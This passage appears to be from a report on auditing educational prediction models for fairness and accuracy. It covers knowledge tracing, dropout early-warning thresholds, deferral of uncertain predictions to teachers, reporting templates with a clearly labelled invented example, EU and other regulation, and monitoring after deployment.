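Hiding the group can also do harm where groups really do differ in what they know. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, worked out the least accuracy a model must lose if developers force its average prediction to be equal for two groups:

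minimum rise in mean squared error = p₀p₁Δ²/R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the students, Δ is the difference between their average predictions in the best model, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the student's state explains. With two equal groups, a difference of 0.10 and an R² of 0.1, the added error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.025. If the state identified every student's group perfectly, the added error would be 0.0025, because the developer could shift each group's predictions by the right amount. When the state predicts group membership poorly, closing the difference means distorting many students' predictions.

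In a knowledge-tracing network, removing group information from the hidden state left most of the difference between groups, because the prediction also depends on the skill the next question tests. Correcting the predictions directly eliminated the difference but raised the mean squared error by 0.021.

The model now overestimates the knowledge of the group that is behind, so a tutoring system will tend to offer those students less help, set them exercises that are too hard and end their practice too early. This is a decisive objection to equalising average predictions in a tutoring system when the difference in knowledge is real.

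### A missing skill: modelling reading separately

When weaker readers do badly on word problems, the remedy to try is modelling reading as its own skill, as Stinar and colleagues propose. The tutor would estimate students' reading skill throughout the course, as it does their maths skills.

Suppose a student has a 0.7 probability of having mastered a maths skill and gets a word problem wrong. With a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1, standard BKT lowers the estimate to 0.23 before the learning step. Now suppose the model also includes reading as a required skill, and this student has a 0.5 probability of reading well enough. If students who lack either skill can only guess, the maths estimate falls only to 0.57, because poor reading could plausibly explain the mistake. For a student with a 0.95 probability of reading well enough, it falls to 0.28.

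Nobody has yet tested this proposal on MATHia. The developer should also add some purely numerical questions, because the model can't separate weak maths from weak reading if every question on a topic is a word problem. Even with a better estimate, a student who struggles with reading may still need simpler wording or help with vocabulary.

There is some evidence that changing the model itself can work where reweighting doesn't. Dang and colleagues cite Barrett and colleagues (2024), who made BKT fairer by extending it to account for time.

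### A new context: adapting a model from another college

If a model fails because it was trained on data from elsewhere, retraining or fine-tuning it on local outcomes is usually the best remedy. Yao and colleagues tested what community colleges can do when they lack the data for this.

Choosing the model from the most similar institution improved accuracy at most colleges but didn't noticeably narrow the AUC gap between groups. To narrow it, Yao and colleagues also trained the model on data from a second institution. They chose one that was similar overall but had the most different student demographics, so that the model would learn from a wider range of students. The institutions didn't have to share records with each other, because only the model moved between them. The researchers also penalised changes to the parameters that had mattered most at the first institution, to keep the second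 round of training from erasing what the model had learned there.

The first model had an AUC gap above 0.10 at 11 colleges. The second round of training narrowed the gap at eight of them and barely changed average accuracy, although AUC fell at some colleges. This evidence is promising but weak. If each college had an even chance of improving, eight or more would improve about 11% of the time. Some improvement was also likely by chance because these colleges were picked for their large gaps. The study had no comparison using a second institution with similar demographics, so it can't show that the wider range of students caused the improvement.

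Yao and colleagues also tried three methods that adapt a model to a new college without using any student outcomes from that college. In pseudo-labelling, the model makes predictions for the new students, treats its most confident ones as true, and trains on them. TENT adjusts part of the network to make its predictions more confident. SHOT adjusts the layers that process the inputs but keeps the final layer fixed.

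These methods have worked well on images, but many of the adapted models predicted retention less accurately than unadapted ones. A likely reason is that the methods reinforce the model's mistakes. If part-time students usually leave the first college but usually stay at the new one, the model will confidently predict that those at the new college will leave, then train on those wrong predictions and become more confident. Only real outcomes can correct the model, so a college that has none should wait for one cohort's results, or collect them in a pilot, before adapting it.

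### A badly placed threshold

Moving a threshold is the simplest remedy because it doesn't require changing the model. Yao and colleagues used colleges' past outcomes to set either one new threshold for everyone or a separate one for each group. Both approaches identified more of the students who would leave, without noticeably changing a measure of overall performance. Only the separate thresholds also brought error rates closer together between genders and between minority and non-minority students.

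In the Advanced Placement study, separate thresholds significantly reduced the difference in how often the models flagged students of different races. Most other fairness measures didn't change significantly, and the gap in how often flags were correct tended to grow. Also removing race from the inputs made little further difference. Cheng and colleagues' significance tests compared four models but didn't account for chance variation from having so few students, so even the significant results need confirming.

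Changing a threshold can't improve how well a model ranks students within a group, so it reduces one kind of error by increasing another. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *Fairness Theatre*. They used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college that buys its early-warning system from a vendor and can't change the model. They built a similar model and tried six ways of adjusting its output without changing the model itself. The table shows what share of the students who later failed, withdrew or transferred had not been flagged for support.

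| Adjustment | Women | Men | Domestic students | International students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 41% | 44% | 56% |
| One new threshold for everyone (GetFair) | 61% | 45% | 50% | 56% |
| Separate recalibration by group | 56% | 41% | 44% | 56% |
| Changing borderline predictions (reject option) | 50% | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Changing predictions that look biased (MBS) | 84% | 73% | 44% | 55% |
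| Correcting the smallest group (bias mitigation) | 56% | 41% | 44% | 77% |
| Thresholds that flag about half of each group (GBCP) | 12% | 12% | 16% | 9% |

MBS almost equalised the shares of successful men and women whom the system correctly did not flag, but it did so by flagging hardly anyone. A college that looked only at that measure would see an improvement while many more struggling students went without support.

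McConvey and colleagues' implementations of the reject option and bias mitigation methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Both methods raised the 92% rate further, so the advisers' lists included even fewer struggling international students.

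Only the last adjustment reduced the number of missed students in every group, and it did this by flagging about half the students. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students. McConvey and colleagues consider this unworkable for personal outreach, but it could suit support that takes less staff time, such as an invitation to a study session.

### Objections to separate thresholds by group

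The main ethical objection to setting a separate threshold for each group is that two students with the same score can get different support because of their group. But the same score may not mean the same risk in both groups. Wisconsin's early-warning system, for example, gave some white students much lower predicted chances of graduating than non-white students who graduated equally often. A single threshold treats those students differently although their real chances are the same. This justifies separate thresholds that correct a measured error in the probabilities, but not ones that only equalise the groups' flag rates.

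For mastery decisions, separate thresholds can leave one group knowing less. In the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 60% and 40%, no one in group B met the shared threshold of 0.75 on calibrated predictions, so they all kept practising. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.70 would give both groups equal error rates, but 27% of the group B students who stopped practising would lack the skill, compared with 14% in group A. Lowering the threshold is therefore the wrong correction if practice is meant to teach everyone the skill.

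The law differs between countries. According to McConvey and colleagues, Canadian human rights frameworks allow institutions to use demographic data to promote equity, and the legal concern is discriminatory outcomes rather than the use of the data. In the United States, race-specific thresholds are riskier for a public institution, because courts apply strict scrutiny to official decisions based on race. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, but that case wasn't about tutoring or student support, so an institution considering such thresholds needs legal advice.

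Using separate thresholds also requires knowing each student's group and having enough outcomes from each group to set its threshold. The Ontario college's test data included only 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown, a category that combined non-binary students with those who had given no answer. None of the six adjustments worked reliably for this group.

Some alternatives avoid demographic labels. Stinar and colleagues suggest setting a different mastery level for each skill and applying it to every student. They also cite Prihar and colleagues, who found that students learned significantly more with a lower mastery threshold because they had time for more topics. Slower learners could still learn less even if the average rises, so a tester should check the effect on each ability group before lowering the threshold.

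The amount of help available may matter more than the threshold. In Hounzinhin and colleagues' simulated tutor, the tutor's goal and its budget for help affected outcomes more than hiding students' group membership did. They warn against levelling down, where a gap narrows while one group's knowledge falls. Setting a minimum level of knowledge for each group guarded against this, and simply giving extra help to the group that was behind did as well.

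### Reverting to a simpler model

Dang and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier model when a new one fails an audit. On Eedi, going back to AKT without its question-difficulty component would narrow the gap, but probably by making predictions worse for everyone.

The tester should compare both the gap between groups and how well each model predicts for its worst-served group. Suppose a complex model has an AUC of 0.80 for one group and 0.77 for another, while a simpler one has 0.76 and 0.75. The simpler model has the smaller gap, but the complex one predicts better for both groups. If the simpler model had 0.78 for the second group, switching to it would improve predictions for the group that the complex model serves worst. A simpler model is also worth considering if it lasts longer without retraining.

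### Passing uncertain cases to a teacher

A system can also defer to a teacher when a model's prediction is uncertain. *Knowing When to Defer* tests this on Eedi with DKT, SAKT and AKT, using Monte Carlo dropout to measure uncertainty. Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network during training, and normally stops when training ends. Here it stays on, and the model runs each prediction 100 times. The more the 100 results vary, the more uncertain the prediction is. The system passes the most uncertain 20% of predictions to a teacher.

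With 20% of predictions withheld, accuracy on the rest was 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher than on all predictions, and AUC was 0.019 to 0.024 higher. Using a standard item response model to decide which predictions to withhold raised AUC by only about 0.004. The study didn't try some other simple options, such as recalibrating the model's own probabilities and withholding predictions when they are close to 50%.

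The models' error rate was about 1.5 times as high on the predictions they passed on as on those they kept. Since about 28% of all predictions were wrong, this implies that roughly 38% of those passed on and 25% of those kept were wrong. Most of the cases sent to a teacher would therefore be ones the model had predicted correctly.

The models declined 16% to 23% of predictions across ability quartiles. The rate was lowest for the weakest quarter, at 16% to 17%, which the study counts as evidence of fairness because the models don't refer weak students to teachers by default. But the models also tend to predict failure on hard questions with very high confidence, so they may decline less often for weak students because they are confidently predicting that those students will fail. To check this, a tester would need the error rates of the predictions the models keep in each quartile, which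 the study doesn't report.

The rate was also higher for Years 9–11 than for Years 5–8, so teachers of older classes would have more cases to review. A separate cut-off for each year group would even out the work, but the system would then keep some less certain predictions for older students.

Sending the teacher every uncertain prediction isn't practical during a lesson. If 30 students answer 20 questions each, referring 20% of the predictions gives the teacher 120 cases. The study suggests that the tutor could instead respond with an easier diagnostic question or a short mastery quiz. Teachers could then review only decisions to end practice, starting with the skills and groups where the audit found the largest gaps, as Dang and colleagues recommend. Nobody has yet tested the method in a classroom, so its effects on learning and teachers' workload are unknown.

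### When not to deploy

A school shouldn't use a model that predicts no better than a simple baseline for one of its main groups of students, even if the model performs well on average. It also shouldn't use a model if a remedy that worked during development fails on the students held out for the final check. When a decision is serious and hard to reverse, such as placing a student in a lower track, the school should wait if the uncertainty interval is too wide to rule out a harmful gap.

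A vendor's refusal to cooperate can also determine how a college responds to a failed test. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that require regular audits and information about the training data and features, grant a right to retrain the model, and set penalties for disparities above an agreed limit. Without such terms, a college that finds a problem may be able to adjust only the model's output, which has the results shown in the table above.

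Sometimes the school can switch the model off for part of its work. If it fails only on exponents, teachers can decide when students have mastered exponents while the tutoring software handles the other topics. If it ranks students well but its probabilities are wrong, the school can still use it to suggest topics for revision, but not to decide when practice ends.

The school also needs to test whatever replaces the model. In Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation, rejecting BKT as unfair and instead moving students on after three correct answers in a row would have nearly doubled the number of slow learners who moved on too soon.

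## What to report before deployment and what to monitor after it

A school can act on a model's test result only if the report shows whether the result applies to its students. The table below lists what the report should contain. The third column gives example entries for Tarn Maths, an invented tutoring system. All figures for it in this section are also invented.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
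|---|---|---|
| Decision | What happens after a prediction, and which uses the vendor rules out | Ends practice on a skill when estimated mastery reaches 0.95. Not for grades or placement |
| Version | Type of model, version number and date of last training | BKT, version 4.2, trained in July 2024 |
| Training population | Who the students were, where and when | 48,000 Grade 7 students in 61 districts of one US state, September 2021 to June 2024 |
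| Held-out data | Which students, places, periods and skills were absent from training | Three whole districts, school years 2024–25 and 2025–26, and all geometry skills |
| Inputs | Each input, when the system records it, and how the tester checked for leakage | Skill labels and earlier first attempts. Changing later answers left every prediction unchanged |
| Baseline | The simple prediction the model has to beat | Logistic regression on the student's and the skill's past success rates |
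| Definition of success | What counts as correct, and what counts as mastery | Correct on the first attempt without a hint. Mastery means four of five on a short test |
| Groups and missing labels | How the tester formed groups, and who has no label | Thirds by last year's state maths score. Family income unknown for 38% of students |
| Limits set in advance | The largest error the school will accept | At most 10% of any group fail the short test after practice ends |
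| Known failures | Where the model should not make the decision | Geometry, and the lowest third by earlier score |
| Testers | Who ran the test and who paid for it | A university team, paid by the vendor |
| Next test | The planned retraining date, and what would bring the test forward | July 2027, or before any change to the model, questions or grading |

The results need a separate table that gives an uncertainty interval for each figure that affects the decision. Signed errors are in percentage points, with a plus sign where the predictions were too high.

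| Tarn Maths (invented) | Students | AUC | Gain over baseline | Signed error | Failed the short test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students, 2025–26 | 6,200 | 0.75 | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) | +1 | 8% (8 to 9) |
| Previous cohort, 2024–25 | 5,900 | 0.76 | 0.05 (0.04 to 0.06) | 0 | No test given |
| District A | 3,100 | 0.75 | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) | 0 | 7% (6 to 8) |
| District B | 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) | +1 | 9% (7 to 10) |
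| District C | 1,100 | 0.72 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) | +3 | 11% (9 to 13) |
| Lowest third by earlier score | 2,000 | 0.69 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | +4 | 14% (12 to 16) |
| Middle third | 2,100 | 0.70 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0 | 7% (6 to 8) |
| Highest third | 2,100 | 0.71 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | −2 | 4% (3 to 5) |
| Geometry skills | 6,200 | 0.64 | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.00) | +5 | No test given |

Tarn Maths stays within the 10% limit on average, but the whole interval for the lowest third of students is above it, so the tutor ends practice too early for too many of them. District C's interval includes 10%, so its result is inconclusive and needs more data. A school could reasonably let the tutor end practice for the other two thirds, ask teachers to confirm the decision for the lowest third, and leave geometry to the teachers.

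The leakage check in the table comes from Dang and colleagues. Before their experiments, they ran an automated test that flipped students' later answers and confirmed that no earlier prediction changed. A vendor can run the same test in minutes, and it catches copying that a check of single inputs would miss. Dang and colleagues also set a minimum group size of 20 students and 200 test answers. A report should give its own minimum and name the groups that fell below it, or readers may assume the model works for those groups.

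For score and dropout models, the report should also give the date of the prediction. *Towards Human-Centered Early Prediction Models for Academic Performance in Real-World Contexts* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses phone-sensor and survey data from no later than the first week of term to predict whether students' grade averages will fall below 3.2. It reports predictions about as accurate as those in earlier studies and made at least three weeks sooner, but mixed results on fairness, explainability and transfer between years. A college that saw only the accuracy figure would not know about this trade-off.

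### Model cards, testing standards and vendors' documents

The closest existing format is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). This short document describes a model's intended use, training and test data, measures and limitations, and gives results for separate groups and their combinations. Much of the Tarn Maths report would fit in one. But a model card has no standard heading for a simple baseline, so a vendor could complete one without showing that the model predicts better than the student's past average.

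The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from three US professional associations, are stricter about use. They require evidence for each intended interpretation of a test score, so a test valid for one purpose may not be valid for another. A mastery estimate works much like a test score, so a high AUC for predicting a student's next answer does not justify using the estimate to end practice. That decision needs its own evidence, such as the short test in the example. The *Standards* were written for tests, though, and offer little guidance on a model that a vendor retrains every summer.

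Vendors publish much less than either format requires. Instructure, which makes the Canvas learning platform, issues "AI Nutrition Facts" for its AI features. These labels cover details such as the underlying language model and how user data is handled, which are useful for a privacy review but don't show how well a feature works for weaker students. Duolingo's responsible AI standards for its English test (2023) cover validity, reliability, fairness, privacy and accountability. They are principles for a high-stakes test and don't include results for the model that chooses exercises in Duolingo's lessons.

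The most informative vendor publications are research papers. Staff at Carnegie Learning, which makes MATHia, co-wrote both the study of a reading model moved between two districts and the one that found opposite errors for weaker and stronger readers. Few vendors have made results like these public. But a paper describes one sample and one version of a model, and a school may receive a different version, so schools should ask vendors for a report on the version they are buying.

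### Which education uses EU law treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text, which lists four uses in education:

- deciding admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
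- assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the second use to evaluations that contribute to a final decision about a student, such as a grade or qualification. Systems that adjust difficulty, give feedback or show teachers how students are progressing would not be high-risk, even though the second use seems to describe an adaptive tutor, which evaluates what students have learned and uses the result to choose their next exercise.

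This reading helps vendors, but they can't be sure it will hold, because the guidelines were still a draft for consultation in May 2026 and can't change the Act. The draft's exclusion of tutors also fits poorly with its list of purposes for evaluating learning outcomes, which includes identifying gaps in mastery and automatically personalising later work. Utrecht University's *High-risk AI* takes a broader view, giving learning analytics systems with AI as an example of a high-risk use. The Commission's view carries more weight than a university's, but a vendor that relies on the draft should be ready for the final version to differ.

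Even under the draft, a tutoring tool can become high-risk because of how teachers use its output. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives the example of a learning assistant that reports on each student at the end of a unit. It is high-risk if teachers also use the reports to decide grades. Tools that place incoming students in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes are high-risk too. By the same logic, a dropout model is probably high-risk if it helps assign students to a lower track, but probably not if it only helps a college offer support.

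The European Commission bases the classification on a system's intended purpose, so a vendor can't avoid it just by having a teacher approve each decision. Separating the mastery model from a grading tool that uses its estimates won't avoid it either, because the Commission would assess them together. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Predicting a student's performance from personal data will usually count as profiling.

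The first item in the report, the intended purpose, has legal consequences because the vendor defines it. If a vendor rules out grading and a school still uses the mastery estimates for grades, the school may take on the vendor's legal duties under Article 25 of the Act. In that case, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a vendor that clearly ruled out any high-risk use doesn't have to hand over its technical documentation.

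Tutoring systems that try to detect boredom or confusion raise a separate legal problem. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the ban on emotion recognition in education institutions took effect in February 2025. The exceptions for medical and safety purposes don't cover keeping students engaged.

### Accuracy and bias duties, and when they apply

The Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to choose suitable measures, document the results and keep checking them, but it doesn't set a minimum AUC or a maximum gap between groups. The table matches the main duties to the items in the report.

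| Part of the Act | Duty | Where it belongs in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, suited to the place of use, and examine them for bias | Training population, held-out data, missing labels |
| Article 13 | Give users the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups | Results and known failures |
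| Article 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, keep it consistent over time and declare the measures | Baseline, results, next test |
| Article 26 | Schools and other users follow the instructions and monitor the system | Decision, termly monitoring |
| Article 72 | The vendor collects and analyses performance data after release | Termly monitoring |

These duties were due to apply to the listed education uses from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

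One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A vendor that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duty that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports one such standard so far, on quality management. Until standards on accuracy and bias appear, vendors have to justify their own choice of tests. A report like the one above is a sensible way to do that.

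The amendments also make some audits easier. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which an auditor may need to compare groups. The new Article 4a lets vendors and schools use such data to detect and correct bias, even when the system is not high-risk, but only if other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would be inadequate. They must protect the records, keep them from other parties and delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. The article doesn't require these checks for lower-risk tutors. Comparisons by gender, family income or earlier score don't need Article 4a's permission because EU law doesn't treat these as special categories of data, but the ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

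### Rules in England and the United States

In England, the Department for Education published product safety expectations for generative AI in January 2025 and revised them as standards in January 2026. Topics include filtering, security, privacy and testing. Developers should test with a realistic range of users and test new versions before release. These standards are relevant to chat tutors, but a school can't assume they cover a tutor that runs only BKT, which doesn't generate content. They also don't specify how equal a model's predictions must be across groups. State schools have a wider duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, and an audit by group is useful evidence that a school has done so.

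The United States has no federal accuracy standard for tutoring models. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, whether or not they use software. Some states go further. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions, which businesses already using such technology must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about admission, educational credentials, suspension and expulsion, and give people the right to be notified and, in many cases, to opt out. They apply to larger private businesses rather than public schools, and choosing a student's next exercise is not one of the listed decisions.

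A vendor selling in all three places therefore faces few binding rules on how well a practice-only tutor must predict. Schools can fill much of that gap by making the report a contractual condition of purchase and of each renewal.

### Testing a model without seeing students' records

Independent testers usually can't get a vendor's data, because the records could identify students. Removing identifying details takes so long that public datasets are often years old. SafeInsights, a US research infrastructure, is designed to avoid releasing the records at all. Zhang and colleagues describe how it works:

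1. The researcher writes the analysis as code, using documentation and artificial example data.
2. The organisation that holds the data, such as ASSISTments, reviews the code.
3. It runs the code on the real records inside a secure system.
4. It reviews the totals and averages the code produced, then sends them to the researcher.

For an audit, the code could calculate the AUC, the signed error and their intervals for each group, and return only those figures. Running the same code at several platforms would make their results much easier to compare than those of separate studies that prepare data differently.

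SafeInsights was still under development when Zhang and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper. They compared four knowledge-tracing models using public data on an ordinary system, and designed the code so that they could later submit it to SafeInsights. The comparison shows that researchers can write an audit as code for submission, but it doesn't show that the reviews work smoothly or protect students well.

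The design also has limits that better software won't remove. The data holder approves both the code and the results, so a vendor could block an unfavourable audit unless a contract or a regulator prevented it. Researchers also can't read individual answers, so they might miss a grader that marks "3,5" wrong when the correct answer is 3.5. And training a standard BKT model on a vendor's logs doesn't test the vendor's own model. To make that test possible, the vendor has to store each prediction with its date, the model version and the student's answer. Schools should ask for these records before the first term, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

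### What to track each term

A full audit every term would be expensive, but a school can monitor a few figures to tell when it needs one. The limits below are examples, and each school should set its own based on the harm a wrong decision would do.

| Figure, for each main group | What a change could mean | Possible trigger for a new audit |
|---|---|---|
| Share who fail a short test after practice ends | The tutor ends practice too early | Above the limit set before deployment |
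| Signed error | The guess, slip or learning rates no longer fit | More than 3 points in either direction |
| AUC of the model and of the baseline | The model has aged, if only its own AUC falls | The model's lead over the baseline halves |
| Share of correct answers, supervised and unsupervised | Students are copying answers | The difference grows by 5 points |
| Number of students and answers per skill | The user base or the assignments have changed | A change of more than a quarter |
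| Share of each question type | A new question bank is in use | A change of more than 10 points |
| Share of students with no group label | The audit covers fewer students | A rise of more than 5 points |

The last four figures need no new tests, so a vendor can calculate them every week. The short test gives the most useful figure but also the noisiest. If 60 students at one school take it and the true failure rate is 8%, the number who fail will usually vary between one and nine by chance. The vendor should therefore pool results from similar schools, and a single school should look at a whole year of results before drawing conclusions.

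Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Tracking five figures for ten groups over three terms means 150 comparisons a year. If nothing has changed and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be seven or eight false alarms a year on average. Requiring a change to appear again in a fresh sample of students would cut that to about one every two or three years. For a serious harm, such as a sudden rise in students placed in a lower track, the school should pause those placement decisions while it collects the second sample.

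Successful support makes a dropout model look wrong when it is monitored. Suppose the model gives 100 students a 60% chance of leaving, and the college's support keeps 15 of the 60 who would have left. Only 45 leave, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by 15 percentage points. If the vendor then retrains it on these outcomes, it may predict a lower risk for similar students, and the next cohort may not get the support. The college should record who received support and when, so that analysts can take it into account. Evaluating the model only on students who got no support isn't enough, because advisers probably chose the others for a reason.

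Some changes should trigger an audit even before the monitoring figures are in. These include any new use of the predictions, the addition of a large group of schools, and a new curriculum, grader, language or mastery threshold.

### Why a more accurate model needs a new audit

An upgraded model can perform better overall but worse for one group, though vendors tend to present upgrades as improvements for everyone. For example, a new model might raise the overall AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 while lowering it from 0.72 to 0.70 for students who work in a second language. If those students are 5% of the total, their loss will barely affect the overall figure.

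Dang and colleagues recommend a new audit after every change of architecture, because AKT, their most accurate model on Eedi, also had the widest gap. An audit shows whether predictions for a group got worse or just improved less than everyone else's. It needn't require expensive hardware, since Dang and colleagues ran all 72 of their training runs on one consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

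Upgrading a model can also change decisions even when no group's AUC falls, because a stopping threshold of 0.95 that suits one model's probabilities may not suit another's. A tutoring system that kept its old threshold might never end practice, even though its accuracy figures would show only an improvement. In most runs of Khalid and colleagues' simulation, practice with DKT never ended.

The tester should first run the old and new models on the same students' records and compare their predictions and stopping decisions for each group. These records can't fully show what the new tutor will do, because the old tutor chose the students' exercises and decided when they stopped. The new tutor should then be piloted in a few schools, with the short test after practice ends, before the vendor switches everyone over. The vendor should keep the old version available until the results are in.

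A change to a chat tutor's underlying language model counts as an upgrade, even if the tutoring company has changed nothing itself. The contract should require the vendor to notify schools of such changes. In the EU, a significant design change after 2 December 2027 could also bring an older high-risk system under the AI Act.
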